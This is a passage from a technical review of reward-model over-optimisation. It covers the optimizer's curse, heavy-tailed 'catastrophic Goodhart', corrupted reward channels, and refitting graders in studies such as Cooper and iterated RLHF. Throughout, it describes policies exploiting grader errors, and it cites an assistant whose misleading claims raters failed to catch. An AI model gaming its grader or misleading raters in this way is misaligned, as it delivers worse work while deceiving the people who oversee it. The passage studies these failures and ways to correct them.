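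If all options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and 1.54 with ten. It is smaller when the options really differ. For three options with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ, and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the results are:

| Δ | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
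|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper had much lower disappointment figures, such as 0.22 for Δ = 1, because of a mistake in the simulation. The table uses the values from *Correction to* "The Optimizer's Curse" (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

Errors do less harm when the options share them. An analyst who compares ways of developing an oil field may use one estimate of the oil in the ground for all of them. If that estimate is too high, every option looks too good, but their ranking may well be right. In Smith and Winkler's example, two equally good options each get an estimate that is too high or too low with equal probability. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that the higher estimate is too high. If the errors always match, the chance is 50% and there is no disappointment on average.

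### Choosing the best of 1,000 answers

Suppose a grader scores 1,000 answers and picks the highest. Each score is the answer's true quality plus an error, and the two are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the winning score averages about 4.6. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of the winner's score is error and its true quality is about 2.3.

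The score is twice what the answer deserves, yet selection has still helped a great deal, because a random answer is worth 0. A perfect grader would have found an answer worth 3.24. Whether more queries can close that gap depends on the kind of error:

| Queries per answer | True quality of the winner if the error is noise | If the error is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 4 | 2.90 | 2.29 |
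| 100 | 3.23 | 2.29 |

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the disappointment is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation. Here that means halving every score, which corrects the winner's predicted value but leaves the same answer on top. The choice changes only if some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose a familiar answer scores 2 with an error of standard deviation 0.5, and an unfamiliar one scores 3 with an error of standard deviation 2. With the same prior, the adjusted values are 1.6 and 0.6, so the familiar answer wins.

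Ben-Haim asks where the analyst is supposed to get these distributions. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis offers a partial answer by estimating the prior from the data. Smith and Winkler used this method, according to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). For example, if the scores have a variance of 2 and repeated training runs give an error variance of 1, differences in quality must account for the remaining 1. This calculation fails if all the runs share an error, because it then counts the shared error as quality.

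Suppose next that 1% of the answers always score 10 and are really worth −1, while the other 99% are as before.

| Candidates | Chance that a corrupt answer wins | True quality of the winner | True quality without the corrupt answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.01 | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.02 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | −1.00 | 2.29 |

The corrupt answers do little harm when there are ten candidates. With 1,000, selection returns a corrupt answer almost every time, and the result is worse than an answer picked at random.

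An ordinary accuracy test would show little difference between these graders. On random pairs, the first scores the better answer higher 75% of the time and the second 73.8%. The average error does not matter either, because subtracting 0.11 from every score would bring the second grader's average error to zero without changing any choice.

### Heavy tails

The first grader stays useful at 1,000 candidates because very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies *heavy-tailed* distributions, where large errors are less rare because the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. The paper proves that if a reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some other policy gets an average score as high as you like with a KL divergence from the reference as close to zero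 as you like.

The proof constructs such a policy by moving a small share of the probability to answers with enormous scores. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for every x above 1.

| Answers the policy now favours | Share of its output | Rise in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error above 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| Error above 100,000 | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 |

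If scores followed a standard normal distribution, they could rise by at most 0.55 and 0.07 at divergences this small. In the second row, 99.99% of the output is ordinary, so true quality hardly changes while the score rises sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this result *catastrophic Goodhart*, in which a policy gets unlimited proxy reward but no more true reward than the starting policy had.

Strict selection has the same problem. Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an error, quality is standard normal, and the score is 20. The chance that quality exceeds 5 is about 3 in 10 million, while the chance that the error exceeds 20 is 1 in 8,000. Almost every answer with this score therefore got it through error and is of about average quality. If quality and error were both normal with equal spread, a score of 20 would most likely come from 10 of each.

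Kwa and colleagues prove that if a grader's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. The best penalised policy weights each answer by e^(score/β), as before. Since the score is the sum of quality and error, this factor splits into one part for each. Because the two are independent, quality ends up distributed exactly as it would with a perfect grader at the same β, but the errors add KL divergence. If quality and error are both standard normal and β = 0.5, the true reward reaches 2 with either grader, but the divergence is 4 nats with the noisy grader and 2 with the perfect one.

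The theorem needs tails thinner than exponential, although exponential tails also count as light. Suppose quality and error are positive and their densities fall off as e^(−2x) and e^(−x). As β falls towards 1, average true quality approaches only 1, while the average score grows without limit.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, with a KL divergence of over 13 nats from the original policy. They searched only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible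 sequences, so they can't rule out a few extreme scores.

Gao and colleagues clearly measured over-optimisation in 2022, although it shouldn't occur if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent, and that the features of an answer that earn undeserved points also make it worse. The corrupt answers in the example above fit this pattern. The 2022 reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones.

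It isn't enough for errors to average zero at every level of quality. In a counterexample from the same paper, quality is standard normal. The grader is exact for unusually good or bad answers, but for those between −1 and 1 its error has a standard deviation of 2. Quality above 8 has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, whereas an error above 8 on a middling answer has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵. Selecting for very high scores therefore returns middling answers. Those with quality near 1 need the smallest error to pass, so as the threshold rises, the average quality approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but their point holds either way.)

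Developers can avoid the heavy-tailed case by capping the score, but a cap can introduce a new error. If a trading agent's reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss, the agent has no incentive to seek larger profits or avoid larger losses, and actual financial returns are heavy-tailed. A cap also does little against frequent corruption. If the grader in the 1% example can't give more than 4, some good answers also reach the cap, but 81% of the answers at that score are still corrupt.

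### The corrupted reward channel

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, ask whether an agent can learn to see through corruption. In their model, each state s has a true reward R(s), and a corruption function C turns it into what the agent observes:

R̂(s) = C(s, R(s)).

One of their examples is a cleaning robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, so the observed reward there is 1 whatever the true reward is. They measure failure by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew the environment from the start.

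Learning is impossible without some assumption about the corruption. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so every possible world has a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function reverses the change. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and so behaves the same way. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so a policy that does well in one does badly in the other. Every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. In the robot example, the robot has as much reason to suspect the reward for baking cakes as the shower reward.

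Limiting the corruption to a few states doesn't solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues construct an environment where an agent can reach any state and stay there, most states are good, and at most two are corrupt. With ten risky states, an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can still lose 0.9 out of a possible 1 per step. After exploring, it settles on the state that seems best, but that state is corrupt in another possible environment that produces the same observations.

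The agent in this model observes a state's reward only from within that state. Going back to the shower produces the same false reading, just as asking a grader again repeats its corruption. The way out is to learn about a state from somewhere else, for instance by asking a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn every true reward if, for each state, at least one of two conditions holds:

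- The agent can observe the state's reward from a place that is known to be safe.
- It can observe the reward from more than 2q places, of which at most q are corrupt.

In the second case, a majority is always right, so three observers are enough if at most one is corrupt. The agent's regret per step then falls to zero over time.

When a grader reads only the policy's answer, the text that misleads it is also its only evidence. A program test or a careful check by a person can provide evidence from outside the answer. Adding more graders helps only if most of them are right about the answer in question, and graders trained on the same labels may all be wrong about the same answer.

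When no such information is available, Everitt and colleagues suggest *quantilisation*, which means choosing at random among the options whose observed reward is above a threshold. They prove that if most states are good and at most 0.1% are corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06 per step. In the example with 1% corrupt answers, choosing at random from the top-scoring 10% returns a corrupt answer one time in ten. The average true quality is about 1.05, compared with −1.00 when choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers.

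Quantilisation works here because it ignores how far above the threshold an answer scores. Under a KL penalty, the size of the score still matters. With β = 1, the best penalised policy in the same example gives corrupt answers 99% of the probability, because their score of 10 outweighs their rarity. But quantilisation also gives up the very best answers, and it fails if corrupt options make up most of the top group.

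### Bad labels in the training data

Corruption can also enter earlier, through the comparisons that train the grader. The usual statistical model for this goes back to Peter Huber's work on robust estimation in the 1960s. In *Huber's contamination model*, the data come from the distribution

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P produces honest data, Q can be anything at all, and ε is the share of bad data. Work on corruption-robust learning from preferences makes similar assumptions about comparisons: a small share can have any label, including one that an attacker chose.

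Suppose the better of two answers wins 73% of honest comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of 1 in the Bradley–Terry model. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, regardless of which answer they favour, the estimated gap approaches 0.78 as data accumulate. The better answer still scores higher as long as fewer than 50% of labels are flipped this way. If 10% of the comparisons instead always favour the worse answer, the gap approaches 0.65, and above about 32% the worse answer gets the higher score.

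Contamination is much more dangerous when it is concentrated. Suppose 1% of the honest comparisons are about one topic, and the bad data, which make up 1% of the total, are all about that topic and favour the worse answer. Half the labels on that topic are then bad. The estimated gap there becomes −0.56, so the grader scores the worse answers higher. The other 99% of the honest comparisons are unaffected. More data with the same mix would make the grader more confident in this error rather than correct it.

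Ordinary disagreement between raters is far less harmful. In the Bradley–Terry model, a rater sometimes prefers the worse answer, more often when the two are close in quality. Aouad and colleagues prove that this noise affects only the constant in their guarantee and leaves the rate of their scaling law unchanged.

Their proof uses a simple grader that compares every pair of answers in a set once and scores each answer by its share of wins. With 300,000 comparisons, the set can contain 774 answers, each compared 773 times, so chance shifts an answer's share of wins by only about two percentage points. As the set grows, the loss from choosing by wins instead of by true reward goes to zero.

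In the experiments, noise changed 33.6% of the labels, which the researchers drew once and kept fixed. The peak gold score still rose with the amount of data roughly as predicted, although for the smallest proxy the plain logarithm now fitted marginally better than its square root (95.4% of the variation against 95.1%). Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels need more data before the predicted pattern appears clearly. The results support the view that a grader can learn when a third of its labels are wrong, provided the mistakes are independent and concentrated on close calls, but they don't extend to raters who share a misconception.

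### Errors of judges and simulators

Most real graders make both kinds of error. The test of asking again sorts the common ones as follows:

| Source of error | If you ask again | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A judge's verdict varies between samples | The error changes | Noise |
| A judge prefers answers that contain certain key terms | The error stays | Corruption |
| A reward model overrates an unfamiliar answer | The error stays | Corruption, often from estimation error |
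| Raters differ in taste, with a new rater each time | The error changes | Noise |
| Raters share a false belief | The error stays | Corruption |
| A world model has the right probabilities but returns one sampled outcome | The error changes | Noise |
| A world model shows a robot succeeding too often | The error stays | Corruption |

The two world-model errors often occur together. Suppose a robot's movement succeeds 30% of the time, but the world model simulates success 60% of the time. Each simulation gives 0 or 1, and averaging 1,000 of them reliably gives about 0.6, which is still double the true rate. Realistic variety in the simulated outcomes is therefore not evidence that their average is right.

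Developers can turn noise into corruption or the reverse, sometimes without meaning to. If a simulator always uses the same random seed for the same action, a lucky outcome becomes permanent, and a policy can learn to repeat it. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first makes the same mistake as long as the order stays the same, but shuffling the answers before each call turns that mistake into noise, which averaging can remove. Raising the temperature in Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom simulation worked in a similar way.

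## Retraining the grader with labels from outside the loop

An outside label can reveal corruption that running the grader again can't remove. Developers can therefore collect new outside labels during training, refit the grader to them, and continue training the policy. If they do this repeatedly, the policy and the grader each change in response to the other, which is called *co-adaptation*.

Wahi separates co-adaptation from two other processes:

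| Process | Policy | Grader | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by a fixed procedure | Fixed | Fixed | Best-of-64 with one reward model |
| Adaptation to a fixed grader | Changes | Fixed | Reinforcement learning against one reward model |
| Co-adaptation | Changes | Changes | Reinforcement learning with a reward model refitted each round |

Prompts can change too, as when a team revises a judge's prompt after finding that a rewritten task prompt exploits it. A remedy for one process may not work for another, so it matters which one is happening.

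Scores are also harder to interpret under co-adaptation, because each refit of the grader changes the scale. If a refit lowers the scores of answers that the policy has been using to exploit the grader, the average reward drops even though the policy hasn't changed. Comparing two rounds therefore requires a measure that stays fixed.

### One round of refitting

Write πₖ for the policy and r̂ₖ for the grader after round k. A round has two steps:

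1. Sample answers from the current policy πₖ₋₁, get outside labels for them, and fit the grader r̂ₖ to these labels, usually together with earlier ones.
2. Train the policy πₖ to maximise its average score from r̂ₖ, minus any KL penalty.

The main argument for refitting is that the new labels cover what the policy now does, including errors it has begun to exploit. In the earlier example with five possible answers, the grader badly overrated d and e, which made up 3.5% and 0.5% of the starting policy's output. Under best-of-64 selection, they make up 65% and 27%. The chance that a sample of 20 answers includes each of them is:

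| Source of the 20 answers | Includes d | Includes e |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 51% | 10% |
| Best-of-64 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |

If the refit gives d and e their true values and leaves the other scores unchanged, c has the highest score. Best-of-64 then returns c almost every time, and the average true reward rises from 0.35 to 0.90. The errors were easy to find because the policy exploited them.

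### Refitting at every step

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on mathematics problems and refitted the grader at every step. The grader, a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters, received the problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution, and scored the solution between 0 and 1.

The outside labels came from Math-Verify, a rule-based program that extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the reference answer. In a test on labelled solutions, 345 of the 360 it accepted were correct (96%), but it accepted only 63% of all the correct ones because it can't parse answers in unusual formats. The researchers therefore used it to identify correct solutions for refitting, and used the more flexible reward model to score the policy.

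Each training step went as follows:

1. The policy wrote 16 solutions to each problem, the grader scored them, and training updated the policy.
2. For each problem, the researchers' program picked at random one solution that the rule accepted.
3. A language model, another copy of the policy's starting model, rewrote this solution so that it ended in a wrong answer. It tried again until the rule rejected the result.
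4. Training updated the grader to score the original above the rewritten version, using the Bradley–Terry loss. Problems without a valid pair contributed nothing.

A rejection by the rule is weaker evidence than an acceptance. In the test above, 204 of the 738 rejected solutions were correct. Rejections of the rewritten solutions are probably more reliable, because those solutions started from a format the rule could read and the rewriting model was told to make the answer wrong.

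Accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, was as follows for two policies:

| Reward during training | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 29.6% |
| Rule only | 57.6% | 34.2% |
| Fixed grader | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Grader refitted at every step | 58.1% | 34.9% |

With the fixed grader, the Qwen policy's accuracy dropped from 58% to below 52% after about step 120, while its training reward jumped to nearly 1. The much lower figure in the table suggests that accuracy kept falling. With the refitted grader, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy didn't collapse.

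Refitting the grader improved results greatly over the fixed grader but only slightly over the rule alone. Across five mathematics tests, the Qwen policy averaged 58.0% with the refitted grader and 57.5% with the rule, and the results table gives no error margins. An automatic check good enough to keep a grader accurate may also be good enough to serve as the reward.

The reason the refits worked is unclear. The policy's own wrong solutions never became negative examples, so no label directly marked an exploit as bad. Training on correct solutions from the current policy may have raised their scores relative to the exploits. Alternatively, the grader may have changed so often that no exploit scored highly for long. Hong and colleagues favour an explanation like the first, in which the updates correct the grader's boundary between right and wrong. One could test this by refitting a grader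 equally often on old solutions and checking whether accuracy still holds up.

The retrained grader's accuracy on ordinary solutions stayed around 89.7%, compared with 89.4% for the fixed grader. This test therefore did not reveal that the policy could exploit one grader much more than the other.

### Refitting in rounds

Human raters can't label new answers at every training step, so developers usually work in rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a gold reward model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had done for a single round. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million and most of the graders 70 million. In each round, the gold model compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a new grader and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. They ran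 most set-ups with eight random seeds.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, however the comparisons were combined. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and slight over-optimisation remained in every set-up.

The researchers varied three choices:

| Choice | Options | Result |
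|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for training the grader | All rounds, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or the latest round | All rounds did best, and the sample did slightly better than the latest round |
| Grader used as the reward | The latest, the mean or minimum of all graders' scores, or one grader with averaged weights | Similar results at 70 million parameters; the mean and minimum improved most with graders of 160 million |
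| Starting point for the policy | The original policy, the previous round's policy, or a point between earlier weights | The original policy was most reliable |

The first choice provides evidence that the source of the labels matters. When the grader used only the latest comparisons, it had 1,000 in both round one and round four, and the policy restarted from the same point. Yet the collapse at high divergence disappeared, so labelling answers from an already optimised policy helped without more labels. This set-up had only four runs, though.

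Using all the comparisons helped further, especially between 50 and 200 nats. This grader had up to 4,000 comparisons, so the improvement could come from having more labels or from having labels that covered several policies. The fixed-size sample also covered several policies but did only slightly better than the latest round alone, which suggests that the number of labels mattered more.

Correcting the grader doesn't automatically correct a policy that has already learned to exploit it. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy samples. If a good answer's probability has fallen to 1 in 100,000, it has about a 0.3% chance of appearing among 256 samples, however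 highly the new grader would score it.

Starting from a point between earlier sets of weights worked better and improved steadily over the rounds, but it couldn't recover the most over-optimised runs. Returning to the original policy avoids this problem but discards what the previous rounds of policy training achieved.

Repeatedly refitting the grader may not converge. A grader is *performatively stable* if refitting it to the outputs of the policy trained against it gives the same grader. Refitting provably converges to such a grader under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the grader causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally violates this condition.

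Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B 50% each, and refitting the grader changes A's score lead over B from 0.01 to −0.01. Under the formula for the best penalised policy, A's share falls from 52% to 48% if the KL penalty has strength 0.1, but from over 99.99% to under 0.01% if it has strength 0.001. With a weak penalty, a tiny correction to the grader can produce a completely different policy, whose answers the new grader may never have been trained on.

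### Fresh answers with old labels

A grader can train on the policy's latest answers without labels showing which of them are better. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes such a system. One language model, the generator, reads a prompt and eight answers from the current policy and writes a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria. A second, frozen language model checks each answer against the criteria. An answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

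The generator learns from two signals. The first rewards criteria that divide the current answers. If a share v of the answers meets a criterion, the reward is v(1 − v), which is 0.25 when four of eight answers pass and 0 when all do. The reward doesn't depend on which four pass, so a criterion that only the four worse answers meet gets as much as one that only the four better answers meet. The second signal rewards criteria that favour better answers. The frozen model applies the same criteria to older answers from a dataset that already ranks them, and the reward is higher if the scores match that ranking.

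The researchers first trained the generator on the original policy's answers and used it to train the policy. They then trained the generator further, either on the improved policy's answers or on the original ones. The improved policy's answers helped the generator more, while continuing with the original answers sometimes made it worse. The updated generator also improved the policy further on four chat and writing benchmarks, by more than the old generator did.

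Other language models judged the answers on those benchmarks, so a shared preference among models could account for some of the policy's gain. The experiment supports keeping the grader's inputs current, but it can't show the value of outside labels on current answers because the system had none.

The ranked answers contributed surprisingly little. On six tests of agreement with annotated preferences, the average accuracy was:

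| Generator | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 37.8% |
| Trained only on ranked answers | 52.7% |
| Trained only to divide current answers | 56.9% |
| Trained on both signals | 58.1% |

These tests count a tie as a mistake, so a generator that merely gives answers different scores gets some comparisons right by luck. Beyond luck, the models' existing sense of quality probably did much to determine which answer scored higher, since the generator's instructions tell it to phrase criteria so that "yes" means good. If so, most of the improvement came from within the system. The signal for telling current answers apart can't correct the models if they overrate a certain kind of answer.

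### Repairing a world model

The same method can correct predictions instead of valuations, as long as the labels are about what would happen. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose showing people two simulated outcomes and asking which is more realistic. Someone judging realism will reject an attempt in which the simulated agent reaches its goal faster by passing through a wall, but might choose it if asked which attempt was better, which would reinforce the error.

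The training uses the Bradley–Terry model with the log-probability of each outcome in place of its score. For a single step, this gives a simple result. If the world model assigns the two outcomes probabilities p₁ and p₂, the predicted chance that a person finds the first more realistic is

p₁ / (p₁ + p₂).

Suppose the model gives the agent a 30% chance of stopping at the wall and a 60% chance of passing through. The predicted chance that a person chooses stopping over passing through is then one third. When the person chooses stopping, training raises its probability relative to that of passing through.

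RENEW asks about situations where several copies of the world model disagree, since these are where the model is most likely to be wrong. The researchers compared this with asking about random situations, using 1,600 labels in simulated mazes. The share of correctly predicted steps was:

| Maze | Before repair | Random questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
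| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, training on 100,000 labels for random situations increased the average prediction error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW reduced it to 0.026. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that training on random situations overwrote predictions that were already correct.

Comparisons carry little information. A world model built from comparisons alone needed about a million of them to roughly match one built from 1,000 recorded steps. Recordings are therefore better where developers can get them, as in the robot experiment, where the world model learned from new recordings how a gripper really moves. Comparisons make more sense when trying the action for real would be dangerous.

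The maze figures also make the results look closer to practice than they are. A program with access to the true rules supplied all the labels, so the experiments don't show how well people would label the same data. The simulated actions were random, and the researchers measured prediction errors instead of training a policy in the repaired model. An optimised policy might concentrate on the 3% to 5% of predictions that were still wrong, especially any errors shared by all copies of the model.

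### Keeping the policy where the grader is accurate

Refitting moves the grader's accuracy towards the policy. One can also push the policy towards behaviour that the grader already judges accurately. Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy to maximise

average real return − λ · (average squared error of the evaluator).

The evaluator predicts the return (the discounted total reward) from a few short test episodes, and λ sets how much the prediction's accuracy matters. This is meant to produce a policy whose performance developers can estimate reliably before they deploy it.

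With a fixed evaluator, greater accuracy can reduce performance. Suppose a policy's score is its return minus λ times its squared error. Policy A has a return of 10 and a squared error of 4, and policy B has a return of 8 and a squared error of 1. A scores higher at λ = 0.5 (8 to 7.5), but B scores higher at λ = 1 (7 to 6), despite its lower return.

Deshmukh and colleagues prove that raising λ can never increase the chosen policy's return or its error. Let π₁ be the best policy at λ₁ and π₂ the best at a larger λ₂, with returns J₁ and J₂ and errors L₁ and L₂. Since each is best at its own λ,

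J₁ − λ₁L₁ ≥ J₂ − λ₁L₂ and J₂ − λ₂L₂ ≥ J₁ − λ₂L₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(L₁ − L₂) ≥ 0, so L₂ is at most L₁. The first inequality then implies that J₂ is at most J₁.

In three simple video games, raising λ with a frozen evaluator reduced both error and return. When the researchers kept refitting the evaluator to real returns from recent policies, returns stayed close to those from ordinary training and the error generally remained low. In three simulated robot tasks, returns were between 99.9% and 105.2% of those from ordinary training. In two of these tasks, the evaluator's error was lower than that of the standard estimation methods the researchers applied to ordinary policies.

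This policy had no reason to inflate the evaluator's prediction, because its main reward was the real return, but a policy does have a reason to inflate a grader's score when that score replaces the true reward. To apply the penalty in that case, developers would need outside labels to estimate the grader's error, and if they had a label for every answer, they could use the labels as the reward. The method would help only if they could learn from a limited number of labels which kinds of answer the grader gets wrong. If the grader or the policy supplied the labels instead, a low error would only mean that the grader and the policy agreed.

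### What a refit can't correct

Labels from outside the loop can all contain the same mistake. If raters consistently overrate confident answers by 2 points, more labels bring the grader closer to overrating them by 2 points as well, and the policy becomes steadily more confident. In the shopping experiments, people who hadn't seen the outcome rated the misleading assistant about as highly as the honest one, so new ratings of that kind would not have exposed its false claims in any round. Math-Verify has a similar flaw because it checks only the final answer, so it accepts faulty reasoning that happens to end correctly. The experiments by Wolf and colleagues can't measure this problem, because they treat the gold model's labels as correct by definition.

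Even correct labels cover only answers the policy has already produced. Suppose the five-answer example also has a worthless answer f, with a starting probability of 0.01% and the highest score. Best-of-64 returns f only 0.6% of the time, so a sample of 20 labelled outputs has an 88% chance of missing it. If developers then correct the grader's scores for d and e and increase the number of candidates to 10,000, selection returns f 63% of the time. When one round of corrections succeeds, developers may therefore optimise harder, which exposes errors that the previous labels missed.

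Refitting the grader more often gives the policy less time to exploit each version, but it requires labels faster. Math-Verify is a program, so it could supply up to one pair per problem at every step. Wolf and colleagues trained the policy for thousands of steps between refits, and each time the distribution of the grader's scores again diverged from that of the gold scores at high KL divergence. If the labels came from real outcomes that took a month to observe, the delay between refits would be even longer.

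It may also matter whether developers retrain the grader from scratch or fine-tune the previous version. Retraining from scratch changes the grader's estimation errors, so an exploit that the policy has learned may stop working even if no new label covers it. Fine-tuning starts from the old weights and may keep the error behind the exploit. But retraining from scratch also creates new errors elsewhere, and the new grader's errors will partly resemble the old one's if it starts from the same pretrained model and uses many of the same labels.

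None of these experiments directly compared restarting the grader with fine-tuning it, and they used different tasks, labels and refitting schedules, so they don't show which is better. Wolf and colleagues restarted every grader from the same pretrained model, and some over-optimisation remained. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned theirs and still avoided the collapse, so keeping the old weights doesn't always preserve the exploits. Fine-tuning carries a different risk in Sokoban, where training on random questions made the world model worse. A fair test would fine-tune one copy of an exploited grader on new labels, train another grader from scratch on the same labels, and measure the true reward of policies optimised against each.

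## Joint drift when the grader and policy learn from each other

Cooper and iterated RLHF both used labels from outside the loop. Cooper's came from a checking program, and iterated RLHF's came from a gold reward model. For many tasks no such source exists or it is too expensive, so developers refit the grader to labels that the system itself produces. These can be the grader's own verdicts, the policy's most common answers, or outcomes from a simulator trained on the policy's data.

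The refit then tests only whether the grader agrees with the rest of the system about the policy's current outputs. If the policy and grader make the same mistake, the refit does not correct it. *Joint drift* is co-adaptation in which the policy and grader agree more and more with each other while both move away from the true reward.

### Settling on a shared mistake

Majority voting is the simplest loop of this kind. The policy answers a question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. According to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), when the number of answers is very large, an answer earns 1 if the policy gives it more often than any other answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of whether it is correct.

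Suppose a policy gives the wrong answer "0" to a question 40% of the time, the right answer 35%, and various others 25%. If each round of training multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by e (about 2.72), the share of "0" rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. The right answer would have risen in the same way if it had started at 40%.

Majority voting therefore helps on questions where the right answer is already the most common one. Suppose a policy is trained on 100 questions. On 60 of them, it answers correctly 50% of the time, and the right answer is its most common one. On the other 40, it answers correctly 20% of the time, and its most common answer is wrong. Training raises its accuracy from 38% to 60%, and it stays there because the policy now gives the same answer to each question every time, including the 40 it gets wrong.

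In a worse case, reported in *Co-rewarding* (2025), the performance of a policy trained by majority voting improved briefly and then collapsed to near zero. In one example its reasoning steps were correct, but it gave "0" as the final answer. If a policy answers "0" to every question, its answers always match the majority, and a neural network that learns to give an answer on one question can become more likely to give it on others. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* cites concurrent work that attributes some collapses to these shared weights, because they appear only when there are many training problems.

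Training without outside labels doesn't always collapse. *Co-rewarding* also tested a version in which the labels didn't come directly from the current policy, and training stayed stable on both training sets where majority voting had collapsed. Another version labelled each question using answers to a reworded copy of it. These methods make it harder for a temporary habit in the policy's answers to produce labels that reinforce it, but the policy would still be rewarded for a wrong answer that it gives consistently, however the question is worded.

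### How a small error can grow

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not a measurement. A grader overrates a bad type of output, so that it scores 0.1 more than the good type. The policy starts by producing each type half the time, and each round multiplies the odds of the bad type by e to the power of the gap in scores. The share of bad outputs is then:

| Rounds | Fixed grader | Self-labelling widens the gap by half each round | Outside labels halve the gap each round |
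|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 62% | 79% | 55% |
| 10 | 73% | Over 99.9% | 55% |

With the fixed grader, ten gaps of 0.1 add up to 1, so the odds end at e to 1. With self-labelling, the gaps are 0.1, 0.15, 0.225 and so on, for a total of 1.32 after five rounds and 11.3 after ten. With outside labels, the total never exceeds 0.2.

By round ten of the self-labelling case, nearly all the policy's outputs are of the bad type and the grader scores them much higher than other outputs, so refitting it would reveal almost no disagreement. The example assumes that self-labelling widens the gap, but whether it does in practice depends on how the system produces its labels.

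### A judge trained on its own verdicts

Suppose a judge passes a certain bad answer on 60% of calls. If developers use each verdict as one training label, the next judge will also pass that answer about 60% of the time, so the error persists without growing.

Suppose they use the majority of five verdicts as the label, to reduce noise. The label is "pass" 68% of the time. If the next judge learns that rate and labels the data for its successor in the same way, the rate rises to 81% and then 95%. For a bad answer that the first judge passes only 40% of the time, the same procedure gives 32%, 19% and 5%. With each round of voting, the next judge gives the first judge's more frequent verdict more often. This helps if the first judge is usually right about an answer, but if it is usually wrong, later judges come to repeat the mistake almost every time.

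*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods in which several parts of a system change together. Among them, RL Tango trains its verifier on whether the final outcome was correct, while CoVerRL starts its verifier from majority-vote answers when correct labels are unavailable. The survey counts both as co-evolution because its definition doesn't depend on where the labels come from, so a system can meet it with or without protection against joint drift.

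### One model as author and judge

A model can come to overrate its own work even if its weights never change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of a language model edit college application essays and another copy score them and suggest improvements. Each of the 23 essays went through five rounds, under four settings that varied how much of the earlier exchange each copy could read. Human annotators then scored all the versions using the same criteria.

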